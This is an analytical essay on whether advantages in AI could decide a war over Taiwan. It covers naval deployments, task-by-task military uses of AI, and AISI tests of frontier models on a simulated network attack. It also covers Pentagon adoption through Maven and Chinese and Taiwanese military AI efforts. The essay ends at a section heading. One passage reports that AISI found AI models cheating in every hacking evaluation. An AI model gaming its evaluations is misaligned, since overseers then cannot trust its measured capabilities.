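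*The Latent Military Realities* suggests that China could need 1.5 million troops to invade Taiwan, if Taiwan mobilised 500,000 defenders and the usual rule of three attackers to each defender held. By comparison, the Allies landed 133,000 troops on D-Day. The estimate is probably too high, because the rule applies best to the place where an army attacks, and Taiwan couldn't have all its soldiers where China landed. But China would still have to bring over far more troops and supplies than its first wave of ships could carry.

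In the autumn of 2026 China showed its naval strength with a large deployment in the western Pacific. On 3 November, Joseph Wu, the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, said that more than 100 Chinese naval and coast guard ships were there. China had announced no exercise. According to an assessment by two American think tanks, the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute, summarised in World Journal's *中國罕見3戰區水面兵力協同行動* (2026), four naval task groups were between Taiwan and Guam, where they could block American help, and other ships formed a ring closer to the island. The deployment included two of China's three aircraft carriers and at least four of its ten missile cruisers.

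The assessment interpreted this as a rehearsal for isolating Taiwan. The ships came from all three of China's coastal commands, which rarely work together in this way, and outnumbered those in *Justice Mission 2025*, China's last announced exercise around Taiwan. Freedom Bunker's *China Rehearses Taiwan Blockade In Unannounced Naval War Drill* (2026) quotes one of the assessment's researchers, who thought Beijing might want such deployments to look routine. If they did look routine, other countries would have less time to recognise preparations for a real attack.

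A Taiwanese security official told Reuters that the drills included simulated attacks on cities, and compared China to a robber who points a hidden gun at a bank teller (The Straits Times, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*). China called the carrier's exercises routine. By 13 November about 70 ships remained in the waters nearer the coast. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, thinks this was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single exercise. The number of ships was not unprecedented, since Taiwanese officials had counted about 100 in April, when 50 to 60 was usual (The Western Journal, *Unusually High Number of Chinese Navy Ships Hit Seas*, 2026).

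Even if Yang is right, China has shown that it can put a large part of its fleet between Taiwan and Guam without announcing why. But putting 100 ships to sea in peacetime doesn't prove that China could keep them there under fire.

### What better AI could change, task by task

**Warning.** AI could search satellite images, radio signals and shipping records for signs that China was about to attack, such as ferries leaving their usual routes or hospitals clearing beds. This would help the United States most, because its forces have the furthest to travel. However, this data can't reveal a decision that Xi Jinping hasn't made yet. In November 2026 analysts could see where the ships were but disagreed about what they were doing. Governments also have to believe the warning. In early 2022 American intelligence agencies predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but many European governments doubted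 them.

AI could help militaries find targets in the growing volume of satellite data. An essay reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025) reports more than 10,000 active satellites, up from about 1,400 in 2015, and predicts that AI-enabled long-range attacks will do much to reduce the advantage of strong countries over weak ones. In an invasion, better targeting would probably favour the defenders, because hundreds of ships would be crossing open water on a predictable route. Over the wider Pacific, it would help China find American carriers, but it would add little against air bases, whose positions are already known. Attacking a ship that AI has found still requires a missile within range.

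**Air and missile defence.** A small improvement in interception can greatly reduce the damage. A base that shoots down 90 of 100 incoming missiles takes ten hits; if better software raises that to 95, the hits fall by half. With AI, a base could choose faster which missiles to intercept and waste fewer interceptors on those that would miss anyway. American bases in Japan and Guam would benefit, as would the Chinese fleet. But an attacker can keep firing cheap missiles and drones until a base runs out of interceptors, after which every missile on target gets through.

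China would gain most from better planning of the crossing of the Taiwan Strait itself. AI could work out how to load thousands of vehicles so that they come off in the order troops need them, choose beaches and tides, and revise the plan as ships sank. But it would not make the ships faster. At 15 knots, the crossing takes about six hours, during which submarines and missiles could attack. The fleet would then have to unload and go back for more troops, day after day.

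**Submarine hunting.** American submarines did great damage to the Chinese fleet in the invasion game, although there were too few of them. AI that picked out a submarine's faint sound from the noise of the sea would therefore help China more than the United States. *The Latent Military Realities* describes how slow underwater drones with sensitive microphones might form a net to track submarines, and both countries are trying to develop one. But sound bends as the temperature and saltiness of the water change, leaving zones where submarines are almost impossible to hear.

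**Drones.** A drone that can choose its own route and recognise a target can carry on after jamming cuts it off from its operator. This would help Taiwan a good deal, because it could launch small drones from the shore at landing craft a few miles away. American drones would have to fly much farther or already be on the island. China has the advantage in manufacturing. *The Latent Military Realities* notes that the American armed forces had about 10,000 small drones when Ukraine was making at least a million a year. Better software makes each drone more useful, but a small battery-powered drone still can't carry a heavy warhead across the Pacific.

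**Logistics.** Better scheduling could keep more aircraft flying and send scarce spare parts where they were most needed. The United States would have the most to gain because it has the longest supply lines. But supplying Taiwan by air would take at least 860 large cargo flights a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported by FlightGlobal. (The article's figures of 36 tonnes per flight and 39,000 tonnes a day imply nearly 1,100.) The US Air Force has a little over 200 C-17s, its main large transport plane, so each would have to make about four deliveries a day into airports that China could bomb. Even if AI doubled what the planes could deliver, they would still fall far short.

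**Cyberattack.** Weisiger thinks cyberattack is where AGI would be most likely to far outperform people. China could use it against Taiwan's power grid and ports, and the United States could use it against the networks that coordinate a landing. He doubts that such attacks would leave an enemy defenceless. Russia had every reason to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine and didn't disable the country, and isolated networks would stay hard to reach. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes the political scientist James Fearon's argument that nobody can properly test an attack on an enemy's whole defence beforehand. Fearon is writing about nuclear forces, but the same problem would make any commander nervous about staking an invasion on such an attack.

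**Persuasion.** Cancian and colleagues assume that Taiwan resists, and say that if it surrenders before American forces arrive, "the rest is futile". AI could help China seek that surrender by tailoring messages to individual soldiers, officials and voters. Weisiger replies that no wording can turn people against their core interests, and that suspicion of enemy propaganda might stiffen resistance. That argument is more reassuring about a single message than about a campaign. During a long blockade, if the government in Taipei was already divided over whether to negotiate, changing a few minds could matter, and a shortage of ships or missiles wouldn't prevent China from trying.

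### What a small advantage could do in a close fight

Physical limits on both sides don't prevent AI from deciding the war. If the two sides are evenly matched, a small advantage can be enough. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of a battle in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting and how effective each one is. If *A* and *B* are the sizes of the two forces, and *a* and *b* are the effectiveness of each unit, then side A wins a fight to the finish if:

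*a* × *A*² > *b* × *B*²

The table shows what happens when side A has the better AI, and its only effect is to make each unit more effective.

| Size of A compared with B | Effectiveness of A's units compared with B's | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.1 times | A wins with 30% of its force left |
| Equal | 1.5 times | A wins with 58% of its force left |
| Half | 2 times | B wins with 71% of its force left |
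| Half | 4 times | Each side destroys the other |

Under Lanchester's square law, if two sides have equal numbers, the one whose units are 10% more effective destroys the other and keeps almost a third of its own force. But a side with half as many units needs them to be four times as effective just to draw. The model therefore supports both views, since AI could easily decide an even contest, but a country short of ships and missiles would need a huge lead in AI to make up for the shortage.

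The model may fit battles at sea and in the air better than battles on land, where troops can hide. *The Latent Military Realities* argues that differences in technology also have larger effects at sea and in the air. British steamships sailed up Chinese rivers almost unopposed during the Opium Wars, and F-35 fighters have reportedly beaten older aircraft 20 to nil in exercises. If the argument is right, Weisiger's lessons from land warfare may understate AI's effect in the Taiwan Strait. But both examples compare different generations of ships or aircraft, so they are much weaker evidence about the same aircraft with software a few months newer.

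Many other things could also decide an even contest. If a 10% advantage from AI would be enough, so might a storm during the crossing, a Japanese decision to keep American aircraft out of the war, or another 200 anti-ship missiles. AI would then be one of several things the result depended on, which is a weaker claim than saying that whoever leads in AI wins.

The effect of an AI lead also depends on which side has it. If CSIS is right that an invasion usually fails when the United States and Japan help defend Taiwan, a Chinese lead would be more likely to change the result than an American one, which would mostly help the side already likely to win.

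Better American AI could still affect whether the United States fights at all. Cancian and colleagues worry that China might attack because it doubts that Americans would accept such heavy losses. Most aircraft losses in their war game happened on the ground, so AI that predicted missile strikes early enough for planes to take off could save many of them. An American president who expected fewer losses might be more willing to enter the war, and China's leaders would have more reason to expect the United States to fight.

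## Whether steady progress can produce a sudden military gap

If a small advantage can decide a close fight, one side might gain it without any leap in AI. AI's general ability can rise smoothly while its success at one military task goes from rare to routine within months. This can happen when a task has many steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the attempt.

### How small gains add up over many steps

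Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 32 steps. The attacker has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, the steps are independent (a mistake at one doesn't make a mistake at another more likely), and any mistake ends the attack. Then:

chance of finishing = *p*^32

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
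| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

Between the first row and the last, reliability per step rises by only 10%, but the attacker makes a tenth as many mistakes, so the attack succeeds 21 times as often.

The size of the gap this opens between two countries depends on how fast they improve. Suppose the leader halves its mistakes every six months and the follower is six months behind. When the leader completes 52% of its attacks, the follower completes 27%, which is a useful advantage for the leader but hardly a new kind of weapon. If mistakes halve every two months instead, the same follower makes eight times as many as the leader, and completes only 7% of its attacks when the leader completes 72%. So a task with many steps can magnify a lead, but a lead of a few months produces a large gap only if progress is fast.

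### Mistakes that cluster and mistakes the attacker can fix

Real mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose an attacker never fails on the half of networks that resemble ones it knows, and gets 80% of steps right on the other half. Its average reliability is 90%, but it finishes about half of its attacks, instead of the 3% it would finish if its mistakes were independent. When mistakes cluster like this, attacks succeed more often at low reliability, and the success rate rises less abruptly as reliability improves.

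Mistakes can also repeat from one attempt to the next. At 95% reliability per step, ten independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success, but if the same obstacle stops every attempt, ten are no better than one. An attacker that learns to get past that obstacle may then succeed most of the time, a more abrupt change than any in the table.

The ability to recover from failed steps matters even more. An attacker with 90% reliability that notices every failed step and can retry it once gets 99% of steps right, so it finishes 72% of its attacks. If it notices only half its failures, it finishes 16%. Retries use more computing power, which gives an advantage to whichever country has more chips. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

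Some tasks need only one success in many attempts. Suppose that one in 100,000 new ideas for breaking a code works. A thousand attempts have a 1% chance of finding one that works, and 100,000 attempts have a 63% chance, so a steady fall in the cost of an attempt can turn a hopeless search into a promising one. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) puts the cost of one long-shot idea from a small team of mathematicians at perhaps a million dollars, and says AI can produce and test a thousand new methods for a few hundred dollars.

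This works best where answers are easy to check. The three researchers, who have all worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, list ways of detecting undersea vehicles among their examples, but a navy would still have to test those at sea. When the researchers wrote, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They also warned that any country that made one would try to keep it secret.

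### The simulated attack of 2026

AISI's test of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network is the clearest recent case. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to finish. It averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

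Anthropic expected to keep this lead for six to 18 months. But on 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had finished in three of ten, the same as Mythos in April. By then, a newer version of Mythos had finished in six of ten.

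The first Chinese model known to have finished is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. Four closed American models had finished before it, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

The average number of steps each model completed gives a rough check on the formula. The third column below shows how many of ten attempts should finish if all 32 steps were independent and equally hard.

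| Model | Average steps completed | Expected finishes | Actual finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Best American models (July) | 28.5 | 8.0 | 6 and 7 |

Every model finished less often than the formula predicts. Ten attempts are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits a task in which a few steps are much harder than the rest. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a model could stall either because a particular step was too hard or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

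There was a real threshold, in that finishing went from impossible to fairly common in a few months, with no sign of a fast takeoff. But it's unclear whether progress was smooth. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

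Neither company necessarily aimed at this result. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. This is the case's strongest support for the idea that a rise in general ability can cross a military threshold, and it makes such thresholds harder to predict.

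China's first success also didn't close the gap. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 scored 32% against an average of 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was wider for the most serious result, full control of the target, which Kimi K3 never achieved and the American models achieved on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

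GLM-5.3, which came out in August, was closer to Mythos. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 also completed three of 13 attack scenarios set by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, so the best American models had advanced again.

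### What a defended network would change

AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model started inside it and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that an AI attacker similarly took over two simulated networks when nobody opposed it.

Multiplying probabilities across steps helps defenders as well as attackers. If defenders have a 5% chance of catching the attacker at each of 32 steps, even an attacker that never makes a mistake finishes only 19% of the time. An attacker that is 99% reliable at each step finishes 14% of the time. A small improvement in detection can therefore undo a large improvement in attack. In wartime, however, an attacker may not mind setting off an alarm if it can do the damage before anyone responds.

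David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that researchers are "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). His company sells AI-based security testing, but the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* makes much the same point about benchmark scores.

AI models' hacking skills carry over to real networks to some extent. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that in the summer of 2026 the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in the networks of government agencies, banks and other businesses. But finding a weakness in a bank's network is much easier than disabling a military command during a war, and the networks' owners could fix the weaknesses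 Tenzai found.

### Using a gap before it closes

A country that has a new capability for three months still has to win something with it in that time. To do that, it needs surprise, a target the enemy can't fix quickly, forces ready to move, and good reason to believe it is ahead.

Public releases give some warning. Anthropic announced Mythos before most people could use it, and governments soon urged organisations to improve their security. But the newer version of Mythos doubled the number of finishes without a new public release, so a rival that watches only product launches could miss a large improvement. Taiwan can prepare without knowing how an attack would work, by giving local commanders orders in advance and practising without computer networks. These preparations would reduce the harm from an attack even if it came as a surprise.

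Software is often the easiest target to fix. Defenders who have the leader's tools can use the time before rivals catch up to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 40 organisations, and OpenAI offered models with fewer restrictions to vetted defenders, including some in allied governments. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using such models to look for faults in its own research platform. However, the White House reportedly urged Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations. Defenders may also be unable to repair a fault they find if the computer is on a warship at sea or runs a power station that can't shut down.

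Hardware takes much longer. The US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. If AI found a way to detect such submarines, the navy couldn't redesign them within months, and Generous and colleagues doubt that a credible modification would always exist. They recommend preparing a wide range of other weapons that don't share this weakness, but admit that this could start an arms race.

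A 100-day gap could close while an invader's ships were still assembling or waiting for better weather. If China had troops and ships ready before it gained an advantage in AI, it could attack while that advantage lasted. An American advantage would help only if China attacked during it, and China would have good reason to wait. This favours China unless the United States keeps crossing new thresholds first, opening a new gap as each old one closes. But Taiwan and the United States would probably see the ships gathering, and could disconnect vulnerable networks or tighten their defences before the attack.

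The leader also has to know that it has a lead. Anthropic knew its own model best, yet it expected to be alone for at least six months when OpenAI was only weeks behind. Wu adds that a leader may not know that a secret competitor exists. Test scores can also mislead, since AISI found AI models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A defender can add to the uncertainty by quietly fixing a weakness and letting the attacker believe it is still there.

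### Why this might win a campaign but not the world

An attack on Taiwan might only require disabling three networks at the right moment, such as those that run air defence, military communications and the power grid. If the attacker has an independent 90% chance of disabling each one, it has a 73% chance of disabling all three. If world domination required disabling 50 networks belonging to several major powers, the same odds would give it about a 0.5% chance of disabling them all. These numbers are only an illustration, and a flaw shared by many networks would make wider success much more likely. But steady progress could quite plausibly make an attacker good enough to disable the three networks and still leave it with almost no hope of disabling all 50.

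A hundred-day gap would also outlast the three or four weeks that most runs of the CSIS invasion game covered. Gradual progress could therefore produce a local military advantage even if it could not produce a decisive strategic one. However, nobody has shown that AI can do to a defended military network what it did to AISI's network.

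## How a lead in AI models becomes military power, and where nuclear weapons limit it

To turn a better AI model into a stronger armed force, a military needs secure networks, connections to sensors and weapons, testing, training and often new equipment. In the United States, these steps have recently taken from a few months to nine years, while American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months.

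### From a released model to a stronger force

In July 2025 the Pentagon made deals with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Google's Gemini reached GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its three million staff, about five months later. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived only on 31 August 2026, more than 13 months after the deals, and are approved for sensitive but not classified data (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). In January 2026 the Pentagon had set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to a law firm's summary (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026).

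OpenAI took 13 months to get onto the portal, though its model may have been quite new when it arrived. If an army fought with 13-month-old models, its country's seven-month lead would not help against a rival that adopted its own models at once.

Staff can also have a chatbot on their network and still be unable to use it fully. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes an official who could do in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, work that took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil didn't let this official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one person's experience, and by July the Pentagon was already teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

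The Pentagon is also short of secure computing power. A senior official complained that the department can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund its own data centres. Until it has them, America's armed forces can't draw on much of the country's large lead in chips.

Connecting AI to sensors and weapons has taken longer. Project Maven began in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts search drone footage. By 2026 the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combined satellite images, intelligence and the positions of American units, and offered commanders ways to strike a target, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief says in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that Maven has replaced "six,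 eight, ten" older systems. Much of the work is getting access to the data. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) gave the armed services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data, which the Pentagon had first ordered in May 2021.

Changing the model inside a finished system is much quicker. Maven used Claude to help find and rank targets for the first strikes on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Hours earlier, Trump had given government agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (News, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief said that Maven had switched to other models "months ago", and that the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was about 90% complete.

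A breakthrough in AI could therefore reach American targeting within months, because Maven already has the data and the connections. It would take much longer to help with tasks that have no such system. The dispute also shows that a country's armed forces may not get the country's best AI. The United States dropped one of its leading models during a war, and in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to classify Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. OpenAI also says its contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.

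Commanders can't know how far to trust a system unless someone checks its results. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and in which American officials confirmed US involvement. Almost nine months later, the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, because then a military can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published nine years after Maven began, examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

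Training can go quickly in wartime. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by late September. But doctrine, an armed force's settled ideas about how to fight, changes more slowly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, thinks his department is very good at using AI for tactics but not at using it to connect supply chains for a war of 90 or 180 days. A blockade of Taiwan could easily last that long.

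The delay is even longer if the new capability needs hardware. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of drones within two years, largely with China in mind. After two years, the Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin reached a seven-year agreement to raise its annual output of PAC-3 MSE interceptors, which defend bases against missiles, from about 600 to 2,000. Lockheed already knew how to make the interceptor, so a better design would not have removed this delay.

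Even fairly cheap hardware has to be available in large numbers before the war starts. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* describes a November 2025 war game about long-range undersea drones. The drones did well at watching for an attack and at swarming ships in narrow passages, but were vulnerable in the shallow water of the Taiwan Strait. The council concluded that the drones would be useful but not decisive, and useful only if the United States had many of them and had planned their use in advance.

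### What faster targeting achieved in Iran

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and the Americans credit Maven with helping them hit 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. One source told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude had cut weeks of planning to almost nothing. These claims come largely from people who built, bought or used the system, and nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same forces would have hit without it.

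The strikes also did not end the war. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers used the Strait of Hormuz because of the danger. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that he had mostly run out of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

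That criticism would apply less to an invasion of Taiwan. The United States wanted Iran's government to give in, and destroying more buildings did not guarantee that. Taiwan's defenders would only have to sink enough ships, so faster targeting would bring them closer to their goal as long as they had missiles. A blockade would be more like the war with Iran because it is a contest of endurance.

Maven would also be far harder to use against China than against Iran. Iran could do little to disrupt the satellites and data links that such a system needs, but China has anti-satellite weapons and would probably jam the links. American commanders who had come to rely on AI to choose targets could lose it on the first day of a war.

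### What China's armed forces are buying

Outsiders know much less about AI in China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that nobody without inside access can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI. It also says that Chinese military researchers see AI-enabled command of a battle as the next step, though a distant one.

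The best public evidence comes from the PLA's procurement requests. Three researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of them from a period of about three years, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The PLA was looking for drone swarms that could find and attack targets on their own, systems to track ships, tools for making deepfakes, and software to help commanders make decisions. Many requests set short deadlines so that the PLA could test cheap versions and improve them. The researchers think the PLA is betting on many small gains instead of waiting for a breakthrough. The requests don't show whether the products worked.

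One such product became public in December 2026. BladeAI, a company in Shaanxi province, had posted a promotional video of less than three minutes on its website in September. NDTV Profit, following The Telegraph, describes software that plans an air and naval blockade of the central and northern Taiwan Strait in nine phases. It examines the weather and Taiwan's forces, then ranks targets, starting with a radar station in the mountains, followed by Taiwan's nine Patriot air-defence systems and the air bases at Chiayi and Hualien. The software then proposes a combination of reconnaissance, jamming and missiles for each target.

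The simulated campaign lasts 48 hours. After 24 hours, China has 32 aircraft left and Taiwan has six. The software then compares conservative, aggressive and balanced plans and recommends the balanced one, which it predicts would destroy 80% of the Patriot systems and crater the runways at both bases. Taiwan has several hundred combat aircraft and China has many more, so the scenario probably covers only a small part of either force.

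The video also leaves out the United States, Japan and cyberattacks, according to Okaz's *48 ساعة لحسم المعركة.. محاكاة صينية تكشف سيناريو السيطرة على تايوان*. American and Japanese forces largely determined the outcome of the CSIS invasion games, so the video can't show that China would win within two days. Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies suspects the narrow scope was deliberate, because the software may be for training officers. Valentin Weber, the researcher who found the video, says in Antena 3's *China a folosit inteligența artificială pentru a simula invadarea Taiwanului* that other Chinese companies simulate submarine warfare or clashes in the South China Sea, but none had been so explicit about Taiwan.

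BladeAI advertised that it had sold its targeting module to a PLA academy, then removed the reference. If the sale took place, at least some Chinese officers can practise with such a tool. But China has had military simulations for years without clear evidence that they help in battle. Defense One (2025) reports that the PLA introduced the second generation of its "War Skull" wargaming system in 2020, and that its value in real combat was still uncertain.

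Good software could also give bad advice if people give it inaccurate information. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) argues that Chinese officials filter their reports to suit their superiors, which may leave Beijing with a false sense of readiness. An AI trained on those reports would repeat their mistakes, and its advice might look more objective than the officials' own. The PLA seems aware that new technology has to work alongside old equipment. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026) describes commentaries in the PLA's newspaper that predict rapid AI-guided strikes, and another that tells commanders to find new uses for older weapons, as Ukraine has done.

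### Taiwan's slow start

Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips, but its armed forces are only beginning to adopt AI, according to Chao and Bresnick (2026), in *Taiwan’s Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*. They read nearly 50 articles on AI published since 2023 by Taiwan's military journals and its defence ministry's think tank. Only about a third discussed the obstacles Taiwan faces, which include poor data, weak digital infrastructure and a shortage of skilled people. The ministry has no common technical standards for AI, so the army, navy and air force could build systems that don't work together. If those systems also can't share data with American ones, an American lead in AI would be less useful to Taiwan.

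The ministry has opened an innovation office and an AI office since 2024, and has begun buying AI software. One contract took effect on 25 September 2026, for software that searches satellite images for Chinese ships, aircraft and missile launchers. It costs about $1.45 million and is due by the end of April, according to UA.News' *Taiwan orders AI system to analyze PLA imagery*. The system should examine 100 square kilometres within minutes. The Taiwan Strait covers several hundred times that area, and the military office buying the software has no military-grade satellites, so the warning it gets will depend on which images others choose to take and share.

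Taiwan's plans to buy drones have met political opposition. Kessler explains in *Can Taiwan Build Drones?* that the opposition, which controls the legislature, passed a special defence budget in May without money to buy drones. In August it rejected the government's six-year drone budget and required the legislature to approve the spending every year. Some of its members fear that the government would steer the money to friendly companies. Manufacturers are unlikely to build large factories for orders that may disappear after a year.

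### Who gains from a military innovation

Two theories about earlier technologies help explain which countries turn an invention into power. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that adopting a military innovation takes money and organisational change. The money needed depends on what each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Armed forces change more easily if they spend on experiments, define their purpose broadly, and are too young to have accumulated many groups with an interest in the existing way of fighting.

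Rich countries keep their advantage when an innovation needs a lot of money but little reorganisation, but a newcomer may overtake the leader if armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Britain had the first aircraft carriers at the end of the First World War, for example, but its navy long treated them mainly as support for its battleships. By the 1940s the United States and Japan used carriers more effectively.

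Horowitz's theory suggests that the country with the best models may not gain most from them. A model is cheap for a government to use, and civilian companies have paid to develop it. The drones and secure data centres that go with it are expensive, which favours the United States and China over Taiwan. The American record on organisation is mixed. US forces took nine years to turn Maven from an experiment into a widely used targeting system, but they have now used it in a large war. The PLA has had no such test, and its officers may be reluctant to report failures. That probably gives the United States an advantage for now. Taiwan's forces are small and have one overriding task, which ought to make reorganising easier, but they have done little of it so far.

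Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, changes the balance of power mainly by spreading through the whole economy over decades, and that being first to invent it matters much less. Around 1900 Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts more widely and became the stronger economy. Ding attributes this to America's large supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt the machines to each trade.

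Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because more of its universities train capable AI engineers and its universities have closer links with industry. He considers China better at producing impressive research than at getting new technology into ordinary firms. His argument seems less convincing for manufacturing, since Chinese factories now install more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Taiwan illustrates his main point, as its leadership in chips has done little to spread AI through its armed forces.

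Ding and Allan Dafoe have also applied the theory to armed forces, and Katzke and Futerman cite that work to support their view that rivals could keep up in a gradual takeoff. But a technology that takes decades to spread through an economy won't affect a war in 2028 much. Ding's theory is more useful for predicting who would win a long rivalry, while Horowitz's is more useful for a war in the next few years, when armed forces would have to fight with the systems they had already adopted.

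### Whether AGI could shorten the delays

The technologies in this history couldn't help people adopt them. An AGI could write the software to connect itself to an old radar, test the result in thousands of simulated battles and teach each officer to use it. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems that work like remote employees to need much less integration than today's models, so adoption could jump once they exist.

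Suppose a new weapon needs six months for access, a year each for integration, testing and training, and then five years for production, for a total of eight and a half years. (These figures are invented, and in practice some steps would overlap.) If AGI made everything except production ten times as fast, the total would still be more than five years. But a new form of cyberattack, which has no production stage, would take about four months instead of three and a half years, so a country with a seven-month lead could use it before the lead ran out.

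Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, but they don't treat design as the hard part of building a strong military. They class designing a drone as a well-defined technical problem, and securing supply chains and reorganising armed forces as "wicked" problems that purely technical fixes can't solve. If they are right, industrial capacity would still determine how fast a country could build any weapon it needs in large numbers.

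Wartime production gives some idea of how fast industry can expand when money is no obstacle. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in the spring of 1941, and the factory reached its peak output of about one bomber an hour in 1944. AGI might have prevented some of the early mistakes there, but workers would still have had to build the factory, make the tools and obtain the aluminium. Robots that could build more robots might eventually remove this limit, though the first ones would have to come from existing factories.

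China has more industrial capacity than the United States in several areas that would matter in a war over Taiwan. It dominates the production of small drones and builds more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, while the United States builds far less than 1%. If both countries had good designs within months of each other, the one with more factories could field more of the new weapons. A modest American lead in AI might then help American forces less than China's factories helped the PLA.

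Many of the delays also had little to do with technical skill. A contract dispute took Claude out of Maven, and a quarrel between parties held up Taiwan's drones. AGI could draft a compromise, but people would still have to accept it. A war can make people agree much faster, as the doubling of Maven's users suggests, but by then it may be too late to build anything.

### What it would take to defeat nuclear retaliation

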